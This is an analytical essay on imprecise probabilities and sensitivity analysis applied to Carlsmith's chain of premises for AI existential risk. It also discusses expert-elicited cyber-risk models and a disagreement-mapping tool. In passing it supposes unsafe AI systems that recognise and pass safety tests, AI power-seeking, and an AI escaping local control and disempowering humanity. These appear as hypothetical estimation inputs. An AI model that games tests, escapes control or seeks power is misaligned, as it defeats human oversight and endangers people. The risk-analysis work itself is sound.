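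The bounds also assume that the premises' probabilities can take any combination of values within their intervals. Suppose the assessor thinks that whatever lowers the probability of premise 3 raises that of premise 5 by the same amount, so that the two always add up to 0.80. Then they can't both be 0.10, and the product interval shrinks to between 1.0% and 9.8%. The assessor can represent this link with a set of probabilities, but not with six separate intervals.

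An assessor should also be sure that the ends of each interval are actual limits. If the assessor thinks each of the six low ends has a one-in-twenty chance of being too high, the chance that all six are too high is usually far smaller than one in twenty. In the simulation with uniform distributions, about 85% of the totals fell between 1% and 10%, so most of the range from 0.14% to 30% comes from combinations that rarely occurred.

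### When the numbers are not conditional

Sometimes an assessor has a probability for each premise taken alone and no idea how the premises are related. The probabilities of two claims still limit the probability that both are true:

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

The upper limit applies because the chance that two claims are both true can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one. The lower limit applies because the claims must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Probabilities of 65% and 80% add up to 145%, so the chance that both claims are true is at least 45%. It is therefore between 45% and 65%, and the 52% found by multiplying is only one possible value.

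For six claims, the lower limit on the probability that all are true is the sum of their probabilities minus 5, or zero if that is negative. Carlsmith's six figures add up to 3.85, so if they were unconditional, the lower limit would be zero. The upper limit would be the smallest of the six, 40%. The overall probability is therefore less constrained by six exact unconditional probabilities than by wide ranges for six conditional ones. An assessor who has trouble deciding whether to estimate the probability of each step on its own or given the earlier steps has a larger problem than the width of the ranges.

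### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends using Dempster–Shafer theory, a related way to separate evidence from ignorance. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance.

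Lohn's example is a six-sided die with a star on one face, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces might have stars too. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces already seen. Lohn writes the assessment as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

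To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. An expert with the first triplet has ample evidence on both sides and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.997. A policymaker couldn't tell these experts apart if both reported only "25%".

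The 25% comes from a study in which a group concerned about AI gave that probability of human extinction by 2100, while a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief, because the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group produce exactly those probabilities. The groups would then agree on the case that extinction will happen and differ only on the case that it won't. Lohn doubts this happened, since the concerned group cited positive reasons for worry, such as intelligent species having driven others extinct, but the study didn't include the questions that would settle it.

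The conversion formula is the weakest part of the proposal. It assumes that the unknown would divide in the same proportions as the known, which is reasonable for a die but less so for an argument about AI. Splitting the ignorance equally instead would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into about 50%. The formula also gives 100% whenever there is no evidence against a claim, however little there is in favour. For example, treating the illustrative range for premise 6, 90% to 100%, as a Belief and a Plausibility gives a probability of 100%.

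In a chain, the result also depends on when the assessor converts the ranges to single probabilities. Converting each of the six illustrative ranges before multiplying gives 2.9%, while multiplying the ranges first and converting the result gives 0.2%. An assessor of a decomposed estimate should therefore keep the Belief and Plausibility pairs unconverted. For a single body of evidence, they behave like lower and upper probabilities, so the chain still gives a range of 0.14% to 30%.

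The questions behind the triplet are more useful than the formula. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For premise 5, an expert might answer that there is little evidence for or against permanent disempowerment. Lohn accepts that these answers are still guesses. Experts also have less practice giving them than giving probabilities.

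### Combining experts who disagree

Dempster–Shafer theory also has rules for combining evidence from several sources. Lohn applies them to two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends mostly on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent.

| What the rest means | The two experts | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
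| Certainty of no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0] | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.70] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.70] | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

Both rules multiply every part of one triplet by every part of the other. If both parts support the same outcome, or one supports an outcome and the other is ignorance, the product counts towards that outcome. If one part supports catastrophe and the other rules it out, the product counts as conflict. In the middle row, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71 so that the triplet adds up to 1 again. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance.

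Discarding the conflict can have absurd results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and a 1% probability of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% probability of concussion and a 1% probability of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, which makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves a Belief of 0.0001 in the tumour and treats the other 0.9999 as ignorance.

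Dempster's rule is defensible here if both doctors are completely reliable, because each has then ruled out the other's main diagnosis and only the tumour is left. But it is a mistake to treat them as completely reliable when they contradict each other so sharply. If each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives about 47% each to meningitis and concussion and only 1% to the tumour. Anyone who uses the rule to combine AI experts' estimates should first make a similar allowance for unreliability, because some experts are nearly certain of disaster and others nearly certain of safety.

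Both rules also require independent evidence, but most people who estimate AI risk have read many of the same arguments. In the last row of the table, the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own because the rules count the experts as separate sources. For experts who interpret shared evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging. It gives a combined Belief of 0.052, between the experts' figures of 0.045 and 0.06. Lohn calls the variety of rules, and the strange results they can produce, an important shortcoming.

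### The argument for imprecise credences

Many philosophers claim that some questions have no single right probability. This is a stronger reason for using an interval, which could otherwise simply mean that nobody has worked out the right number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example of the kind of case they have in mind. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to favour 54% over 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't change this.

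Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of exactly 50% in heads. Joyce would use the whole interval from 0 to 1 for a coin of unknown bias, because the evidence doesn't rule out any value. If Joyce is right, Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 is more precise than his arguments justify.

People's choices also suggest that they distinguish between known and unknown probabilities. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. An interval of 0 to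 2/3 for blue can explain both choices if people prefer bets whose odds they know. Some experiments have found the pattern to be less common than researchers usually assume. One alternative explanation is that people distrust whoever offers the bet.

Defenders of single numbers reply that resilience already captures the difference between the coins. They also object that an interval's exact ends are as hard to justify as an exact probability. Why should the interval for premise 3 start at 10% and not 5%? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief need only be as complicated as its purpose requires. That is a fair answer for a single claim, but the choice of ends matters a good deal when intervals are multiplied. Lowering the bottom of premise 3 from 10% to 5% halves the bottom of the total, from 0.14% to 0.07%.

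### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that imprecise credences fail when someone has to act on them. Suppose a person's probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, and cares only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5.

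Across the interval, the expected value of Bet A ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Refusing either bet therefore seems reasonable, but refusing both means turning down a certain $5. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, because Bet A is attractive whenever rain is less than 60% likely and Bet B whenever it is more than 40% likely. A funder could make the same mistake by rejecting one grant that is valuable only if alignment is hard, then another that is valuable only if it is easy, when funding both was sure to be worthwhile.

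Elga considers several ways to forbid the double refusal. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%, but then the interval makes no difference to what they do. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could commit them to accepting Bet B. But the possible wins and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not someone offered Bet A earlier, so Elga sees no reason for a person who cares only about money to treat Bet B differently. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

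The argument has a gap, which Elga acknowledged in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose the person always chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value, and expects to go on doing so. They can foresee that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and end up with nothing, but that if they accept Bet A, they will accept Bet B too, because holding both bets guarantees $5. So they accept Bet A. However, this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

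Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. They also defend rules that permit, but don't require, the double refusal. A government or funder can avoid refusing both bets without settling the philosophical question if it evaluates linked decisions as a package, because every member of the committee agrees that taking both bets is better than taking neither. Elga's result is a good reason to evaluate decisions this way, but a weaker reason to invent an exact number for premise 3.

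### Evidence that widens an interval

Learning something usually makes people less uncertain, but it can also widen an imprecise credence, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White's example starts with a claim about which you know nothing, so your credence in it runs from 0% to 100%. Someone who knows the answer writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. You can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up. Because the true statement is on the heads side, the coin has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads now also runs from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up, so you could have predicted before the toss that looking at the coin would widen your credence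 in heads.

Safety tests can have the same effect, turning an exact probability into a wide interval whether the system passes or fails. Suppose an AI system is 50% likely to be safe, and a safe system passes a test 90% of the time. An unsafe system's chance of passing depends on how well it recognises tests, and could be anything from 10% to 100%. If the system passes, the probability that it is safe is between 47% and 90%. If it fails, the probability is between 10% and 100%. The upper limit is 100% because an unsafe system that always recognised the test would never fail it.

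Each member of the committee has a definite view of how often unsafe systems pass, and each draws the right conclusion from the result. They disagree afterwards because they already disagreed about what the test measures. The wide interval is a useful warning here that the test means little until someone finds out whether systems recognise it. Because of dilation, a wider interval can't be taken as a sign of less evidence. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar effects arise in a much wider class of theories.

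Another objection is that people who start with no opinion at all, with a credence running from 0 to 1, can't narrow it with any amount of ordinary evidence. A committee member who starts at 0 stays at 0, one who starts at 1 stays at 1, and others who start close enough to the ends remain near them. Walley accepted that a trivial starting point gives a trivial result, and noted that intervals that are almost as wide can still narrow. For example, if a credence runs from 1% to 99% and the assessor finds three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the lower end rises to 91%.

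Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats the problem as more general, while Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it. An assessor of AI risk can prevent the problem by keeping both ends of each interval away from 0 and 1 unless certainty is warranted. The illustrative range for premise 6 has an upper end of 1.00, which no argument that humanity's disempowerment might turn out well could lower.

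Intervals are also harder to score. Single probabilities can be scored with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score only if they report their true beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A forecaster who always answered "0% to 100%" would never be wrong, and no strictly proper rule is available to penalise that answer for being useless.

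### Acting on an interval that spans the threshold

Using an interval instead of a single probability matters in practice only if the threshold for adopting a safeguard lies inside the interval. If the threshold is below 0.14% or above 30%, every probability in the interval leads to the same decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a full safeguard that prevents it costs 5 units, so the threshold is 5%. A partial safeguard costs 3 units and halves the risk. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

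| Option | If the risk is 0.14% | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.14 | 5 | 30 |
| Partial safeguard | 3.07 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Full safeguard | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the single figure of 5.1%, the full safeguard would be the better choice by a very small margin. There are several rules for making decisions with intervals, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main ones.

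The worst-case rule, which theorists call Γ-maximin, selects the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Here it selects the full safeguard, which never costs more than 5. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) draws a parallel with financial regulation, where a regulator can check whether a position is acceptable under a set of stress-test scenarios. The rule always gives a definite answer, but in this example only the upper end of the interval matters, so anyone could make the case for the safeguard look stronger by raising the upper end of one component's interval. The rule also doesn't always favour precaution. If the safeguard might backfire and leave a risk of 40%, adopting it would have the worst possible expected result, and the rule would reject it.

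E-admissibility, the rule Levi favoured, permits any option that is best for at least one probability in the set. Having no safeguard is best at probabilities below 5%, and the full safeguard is best above that. The partial safeguard is never best, so the rule excludes it.

Maximality permits any option unless some other option is better at every probability in the set. Here it permits all three. No safeguard is worse than the partial one when the risk is above 6%, and the full safeguard is worse than the partial one when the risk is below 4%, so neither is better than the partial safeguard at every probability in the set. Troffaes gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility in cases like this. Tossing a coin to decide between no safeguard and the full one has an expected cost of 2.5 plus half the cost of the risk, which is always half a unit less than the cost of the partial safeguard. With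 only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, and here they would permit either having the safeguard or going without it.

A government that wanted an answer may find this useless. Its advisers could still narrow the choice, because Levi's theory allows further value judgements among the remaining options. A government that cared most about avoiding the worst outcome would then choose the full safeguard, and everyone could see that it did so out of caution and not because of a probability of 5.1%. Under the permissive rules, unlike the worst-case rule, narrowing the interval can remove options from the permitted list but never add any.

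One argument takes this permissiveness much further, using imprecise probabilities to conclude that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismissed that argument on the grounds that Elga is right. The argument's conclusion follows only if the intervals are wide enough to leave every comparison open, and the illustrative ranges are not. Even with a 212-fold interval, the government can rule out the partial safeguard under E-admissibility, and its choice is clear if the threshold is below 0.14% or above 30%.

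### What the product interval conveys

The interval from 0.14% to 30% shows only where the total could be if each component could be anywhere in its range. A reader who sees it is unlikely to treat 5.1% as a measurement. It also shows that components with moderate ranges can produce a total with an extreme range, because the ratios between the top and bottom of each range multiply together. The top of the range is 7 times the bottom for premises 3 and 5, but 212 times the bottom for the total.

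The interval is easy to misread because people tend to treat its midpoint as the best estimate. The midpoint between 0.14% and 30% is about 15%, three times Carlsmith's total, even though every component range is centred on his figure. To prevent this, an assessor can report a best guess along with the interval. Lyon (2017) includes both in a single model of belief and presents evidence that having both can make a group's combined estimates more accurate.

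Intervals also don't capture all the uncertainty. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that some uncertainty about general-purpose AI can't be meaningfully quantified, because nobody can list all the ways people might use it. However wide the intervals for the six premises are, they don't account for routes to catastrophe that the chain omits.

The product interval doesn't show where its width comes from, which is its most serious limitation for someone trying to improve the estimate. If premises 1 and 3 swapped ranges, the total would still run from 0.14% to 30%, but an assessor should study alignment in one case and forecasts of AI progress in the other. The six separate intervals should therefore appear beside the total. Holding each premise at a single value in turn would show how much of the width its interval causes.

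## Calculating which components move the result

Sensitivity analysis can show which premises contribute most to the width of the product interval. For a product of six probabilities, most of the calculations take a few lines of arithmetic. They can rank the premises differently because some use only Carlsmith's central figures, while others also use the ranges around them. The ranges here are invented for illustration, so the rankings below only demonstrate the methods.

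### Derivatives

A derivative is the rate at which the result changes as one component changes and the others stay fixed. When the result is a product of the components, the derivative equals the result divided by that component. For premise 3, that is 0.0514 ÷ 0.40, or 0.128, so raising premise 3 from 40% to 41% raises the result by 0.128 percentage points. Raising premise 6 by one percentage point raises it by 0.054 points.

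Each derivative is the total divided by that component's probability, so the smallest component always has the largest derivative. The ranking therefore lists Carlsmith's figures from smallest to largest, regardless of the evidence behind them. Premises 1 and 4 tie at 0.079 because both are at 65%, although premise 1 is better supported. Premise 3 would still rank first even if decades of measurement had fixed it at exactly 40%.

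Derivatives also depend on the units of the inputs. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, suggest correcting for this by multiplying each derivative by its input and dividing by the result. In a product, the corrected derivative is 1 for every component, so it can't rank the premises. A 1% proportional increase raises the result by 1%, whether it takes premise 3 from 40% to 40.4% or premise 6 from 95% to 95.95%.

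Derivatives are more useful when someone can estimate how far an action would move a component. Suppose a research programme would lower premise 3 by 5 points and a new regulation would lower premise 4 by 10 points. The programme would reduce the total by 0.64 points and the regulation by 0.79, even though premise 3 has the larger derivative.

### One-at-a-time swings

A one-at-a-time swing is how much the total changes when one component goes from the bottom of its range to the top and the others stay at their central figures. If the total is a product of the components, the swing equals the total's derivative with respect to that component multiplied by the width of the component's range.

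| Premise | Range | Derivative | Total at low end | Total at high end | Swing in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 0.10–0.70 | 0.128 | 1.28% | 8.99% | 7.7 |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 0.10–0.70 | 0.128 | 1.28% | 8.99% | 7.7 |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 0.45–0.85 | 0.079 | 3.56% | 6.72% | 3.2 |
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 0.50–0.80 | 0.079 | 3.95% | 6.32% | 2.4 |
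| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 0.70–0.90 | 0.064 | 4.50% | 5.78% | 1.3 |
| 6. Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.90–1.00 | 0.054 | 4.87% | 5.41% | 0.5 |

Premises 1 and 4 no longer tie, because premise 4 has the wider range. Swings are also easy to explain, since each is the difference between two totals that a reader can check by hand.

But the table doesn't show what happens when several components change together. None of its totals is above 9%, yet about one in ten simulated totals was above 10%. The size of a swing also depends on the values of the other components. The swing for premise 3 is 1.9 points when premise 5 is at 10%, and 13.5 points when premise 5 is at 70%.

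Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. They illustrate the problem by treating each combination as a point in a cube with one dimension per input. Changing one input at a time from the centre never gets outside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, about 8% with six, as in Carlsmith's argument, and 0.25% with ten.

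### Shares of variance

To include the combinations, an assessor can simulate the totals and work out how much of their variance comes from each component. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index, which Saltelli and colleagues explain as the fraction of the variance that would be expected to disappear if the component could be fixed:

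Sobol index = variance of the average total at each value of the component ÷ variance of the total

Suppose again that each illustrative range is a uniform distribution and that the six are independent. If we hold premise 3 at one value and average over the other five, the average total is 0.1284 times that value. The variance of premise 3 is 0.03, so the variance of these averages is 0.1284² × 0.03, or 0.000495.

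The variance of the total also has an exact formula when the components are independent. For each component, we divide its variance by the square of its mean and add 1. We then multiply the six results together, subtract 1, and multiply by the square of the mean total. This gives 0.00129, so the index for premise 3 is 0.000495 ÷ 0.00129, or 38%.

Premise 5 also has 38%, premise 4 has 6%, premise 1 has 4%, premise 2 has 1% and premise 6 has 0.2%. These add up to about 88%. The other 12% comes from interactions, because the effect of one component depends on the values of the others. More than half of that 12% comes from the interaction between premises 3 and 5.

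There are two common ways to assign the interaction. The total Sobol index counts every interaction in full for each component involved, which raises premise 3 to 48% and makes the six indices add up to more than 100%. Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the components involved and always add up to 100%. They give 43% each to premises 3 and 5 and 8% to premise 4. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, take them from a game theory rule for sharing out joint gains.

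Variance uses squared distances, so it exaggerates the difference between wide and narrow ranges. Premise 3's swing is 2.4 times premise 4's, but its share of the variance is about six times as large.

Iooss and Prieur also list finding the inputs most responsible for results in a particular region as an aim of sensitivity analysis. A reader mainly worried about totals above 10% can do this without a simulation. Even with every other premise at the top of its range, the total can't reach 10% unless premise 3 is at least 23%, and the same is true of premise 5. Any one of the other four can be at the bottom of its range and still allow a total above 10%. Evidence that put either premise 3 or premise 5 below 23% would therefore rule out totals above 10%.

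### Fixing one interval

An assessor who has chosen intervals without distributions has no variance to divide. Ferson and Tucker describe an alternative they call "pinching", which replaces one uncertain input with a more certain one and recalculates the result:

reduction = 1 − (uncertainty after fixing ÷ uncertainty before)

The simplest measure of uncertainty in the product interval is its width. With all six ranges, the width is 29.8 percentage points. Fixing premise 3 at 40% gives an interval from 0.57% to 17.1%, which is 16.6 points wide, or 44% narrower.

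| Premise | First-order share of variance | Total Sobol index | Narrowing of the interval when fixed at its centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| 5 | 38% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 6% | 9% | 24% |
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 19% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 5% |

The premises rank in the same order as they do for variance, but the differences between them are much smaller. Nearly all the width of the interval comes from its upper end, where every premise is at its highest, and fixing any premise at its centre lowers that end. The reductions add up to 148%, so they can't be read as shares of the width. Fixing premises 3 and 5 together narrows the interval by 75%, less than the 88% sum of their separate reductions.

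The reduction also depends on the value at which the assessor fixes the component. Fixing premise 3 at 10% narrows the interval by 86%, but fixing it at 70% narrows it by 3%. Ferson and Tucker warn that people with competing interests can exploit this. For example, someone who wanted funding to study premise 4 could fix it at 45% and report a reduction of 47%, which is more than the reduction from fixing premise 3 at its centre. An assessor should therefore use the same rule to choose the fixed value for every component, and state that rule.

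Measuring the interval as a ratio avoids this problem. The top of the product interval is 212 times the bottom, and fixing premise 3 at any value divides that ratio by 7. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, premises 3 and 5 each account for 36% of the interval's width, premise 4 for 12%, premise 1 for 9%, premise 2 for 5% and premise 6 for 2%. These shares do add up to 100%. However, on this scale a move from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%, though the second adds ten times as much risk.

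### Nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these methods to attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each of its nine models estimates annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The probability of success is itself decomposed, since an attacker has to complete every necessary step.

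For the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change as AI systems became able to solve harder benchmark tasks. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those bounds. After discussing one another's reasons, they answered again. Each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates. The other eight models used simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of cybersecurity specialists.

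Murray and colleagues then fitted distributions to the answers and ran Monte Carlo simulations. Each run took all its factors from a single expert, whereas Bates's simulation had mixed different experts' opinions.

Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo indices to find the sources of uncertainty. This involves plotting the distribution of total risk with and without one factor fixed, measuring the area between the two curves, and averaging that area over the values the factor might take. The index detects changes in the whole shape of the distribution, including some that leave the variance unchanged. In the cyber models, fixing any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and they concluded that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. An organisation using these models to plan research would have no reason to concentrate on a single factor.

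In a separate analysis, they used Shapley values on a logarithmic scale to measure how much each factor contributed to the increase in risk when attackers use AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the damage per attack, total risk would rise eightfold, and the two factors would account for one third and two thirds of the increase on that scale. Again, no factor clearly dominated across the nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

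These results are better evidence about whether the method is practical than about cyberattacks. Where human and simulated experts assessed the same model, the humans expected much larger increases in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### A map of disagreements

Participants in AI Safety Camp 2026 built an online tool that performs similar calculations on a user's own estimates. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes it as a tree that repeatedly divides possible futures in two, for instance into those where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and those where it doesn't. At each division, the risk is

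P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

where E is the catastrophe and A is one of the two kinds of future. The tool shows the derivative of the total with respect to every number the user enters.

Derivatives are more informative in a tree than in a chain. The derivative for P(E | A) is the probability of A, so changing the risk estimate for a likely kind of future moves the total more than making the same change for an unlikely one. The derivative for P(A) is the difference in risk between the two kinds of future. If a user thinks both are equally dangerous, this derivative is zero, and revising P(A) won't change the total.

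Users can also enter ranges. A worst-case mode treats the ends of each range as limits, while an independent mode treats them as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a distribution and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The tool then shows how much reducing the uncertainty in each number would reduce the uncertainty in the total.

Its most distinctive feature compares two people's estimates. For each number, it calculates how far one person's total would move towards the other's if they adopted the other's value. In Herrington's example, A puts the risk at 10% in futures where the danger comes from many AI systems, and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's value would move A's total by 2.2 percentage points, while adopting A's value would move B's total by 2.4. B's total would move more because B gives these futures a higher probability, about 48% compared with A's 44%. Agreeing on one number can also widen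 the gap between the totals, as when A is more pessimistic overall but less pessimistic about that number.

In a chain, the two movements can be very different. Suppose a pessimist puts each of Carlsmith's premises at the top of its illustrative range, for a total of 30%. Adopting the pessimist's 70% for premise 3 would raise Carlsmith's total by 3.9 points, while adopting Carlsmith's 40% would lower the pessimist's total by 12.9 points. Their disagreement about premise 3 therefore accounts for 16% of the gap between their totals when measured from Carlsmith's estimate, and 52% when measured from the pessimist's. On a logarithmic scale it accounts for 32% from either side, so two people who want a single answer could use that scale.

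The comparison can find disagreements only about questions in the tree. In the comments, one reader said the map should also ask how quickly AI will advance and whether current alignment techniques will keep working. Another thought a treaty banning dangerous AI mattered most, and considered the last two divisions, which concern what the AI itself knows and expects, irrelevant. The map also includes the views of prominent people, but an AI generated these from their public statements and the people haven't endorsed them. An apparent disagreement with one of these people may therefore show only that the AI misjudged their opinion.

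### Ranges that are themselves guesses

Every calculation here except the derivative depends on the ranges, so an overconfident range can make a poorly supported premise look unimportant. Suppose an assessor narrows premise 5's range from 10–70% to 35–45% without new evidence. Its swing falls from 7.7 points to 1.3 and its share of variance from 38% to 2%, while premise 3's share rises to 72%. A funder who read only the new figures would put nearly all the research money into premise 3.

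The cyber models provide some evidence on how well experts choose ranges. Murray and colleagues reasoned that people whose best guesses are far from the group's average should usually report wider ranges, because they have more reason to suspect a mistake. They measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that differences in width between experts' ranges can reflect temperament as much as knowledge, though it doesn't show who was right, because the whole group could have been wrong.

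Ranges can create an apparent change in risk. In several scenarios, AI seemed to make some factors less dangerous. One reason was that simulated experts who expected little change gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI. This lowered the mean, although the experts had given little reason to expect a large fall.

An assessor can check whether different ranges would change a ranking. For example, lowering the bottom of premise 6's range from 90% to about 42% would give it the same swing as premise 4. But even the widest possible range, from 0% to 100%, would produce a swing of only 5.4 points, less than premise 3's 7.7. Premise 6 therefore can't have the largest swing if the other ranges stay the same.

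It also helps to have someone test the inputs directly. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) sent a reviewer twelve probabilities, having altered three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, working in a field with many past attacks to learn from, and a reviewer of premise 5 would have much less to compare the numbers with.

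### Dividing or merging steps

Rankings also depend on how the assessor divides the argument. Suppose the assessor splits premise 5 into two steps, each with a probability of about 63%: an AI escapes local control, then it defeats a worldwide response. Their product is still 40%, so the total stays the same. But the derivative for each new step is 0.081, well below premise 3's 0.128. If each step ranges from 32% to 84%, their product still ranges from 10% to 70%, and each step has a swing of 4.2 points. Fixing either step narrows the product interval by 25%.

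Splitting premise 5 into two steps also leaves each step with a smaller share of the variance. If the two steps are independent and together have the same mean and variance as the old premise 5, each accounts for 18%. Premise 3, which had been tied for first, now leads every ranking, although there is no new evidence about it.

Merging has the opposite effect. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, the unsafe systems have a 20% chance of disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. This step roughly combines premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer version, and its derivative is 0.23, compared with 0.13 for the difficulty of alignment. Alignment is therefore the second most sensitive step in the short version, but is tied for first in the long one.

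There are good reasons to divide a step anyway. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper says that smaller steps are easier to estimate and make it easier to see where research would reduce uncertainty the most. But smaller steps can miss routes that an expert would have included in an overall judgement. Experts may also imagine different routes, so their combined answers describe no realistic attack. The paper advises against dividing a step when choosing the parts would introduce more error than estimating the whole.

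A better comparison is between groups of steps that match the questions people ask. The Sobol index works for groups as well as single components, and dividing a step within a group doesn't change the group's index if the group's overall distribution stays the same. With the illustrative ranges, premises 1 and 2, on whether anyone builds the systems, account for 5% of the variance. Premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment, accounts for 38%, and premises 4 to 6, on what happens after deployment, account for 46%. Interactions between the groups account for the rest. By this measure, what happens after deployment contributes more to the uncertainty than the difficulty of alignment does, which is hard to see from the six separate shares.

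### Components that move together

The shares of variance calculated so far assume that the components are independent. Correlation between components can change the mean of the result, and it also leaves no unique way to divide the variance among them. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that a Sobol index then can't be read as the percentage of variance a component explains. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), the first-order effects can add up to more than the total variance.

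If premises 3 and 5 always rise and fall together across their ranges, learning the value of one also reveals the other. Premise 3's first-order index then rises to 86%, the same as premise 5's, and the indices of all six premises add up to about 181%. A total Sobol index measures how much uncertainty would remain about the result if we knew every component except one. Anyone who knew either of these two premises would already know the other, so both have a total index of zero. An assessor could truthfully report that premise 3 explains 86% of the variance or that it adds nothing to what the other premises reveal.

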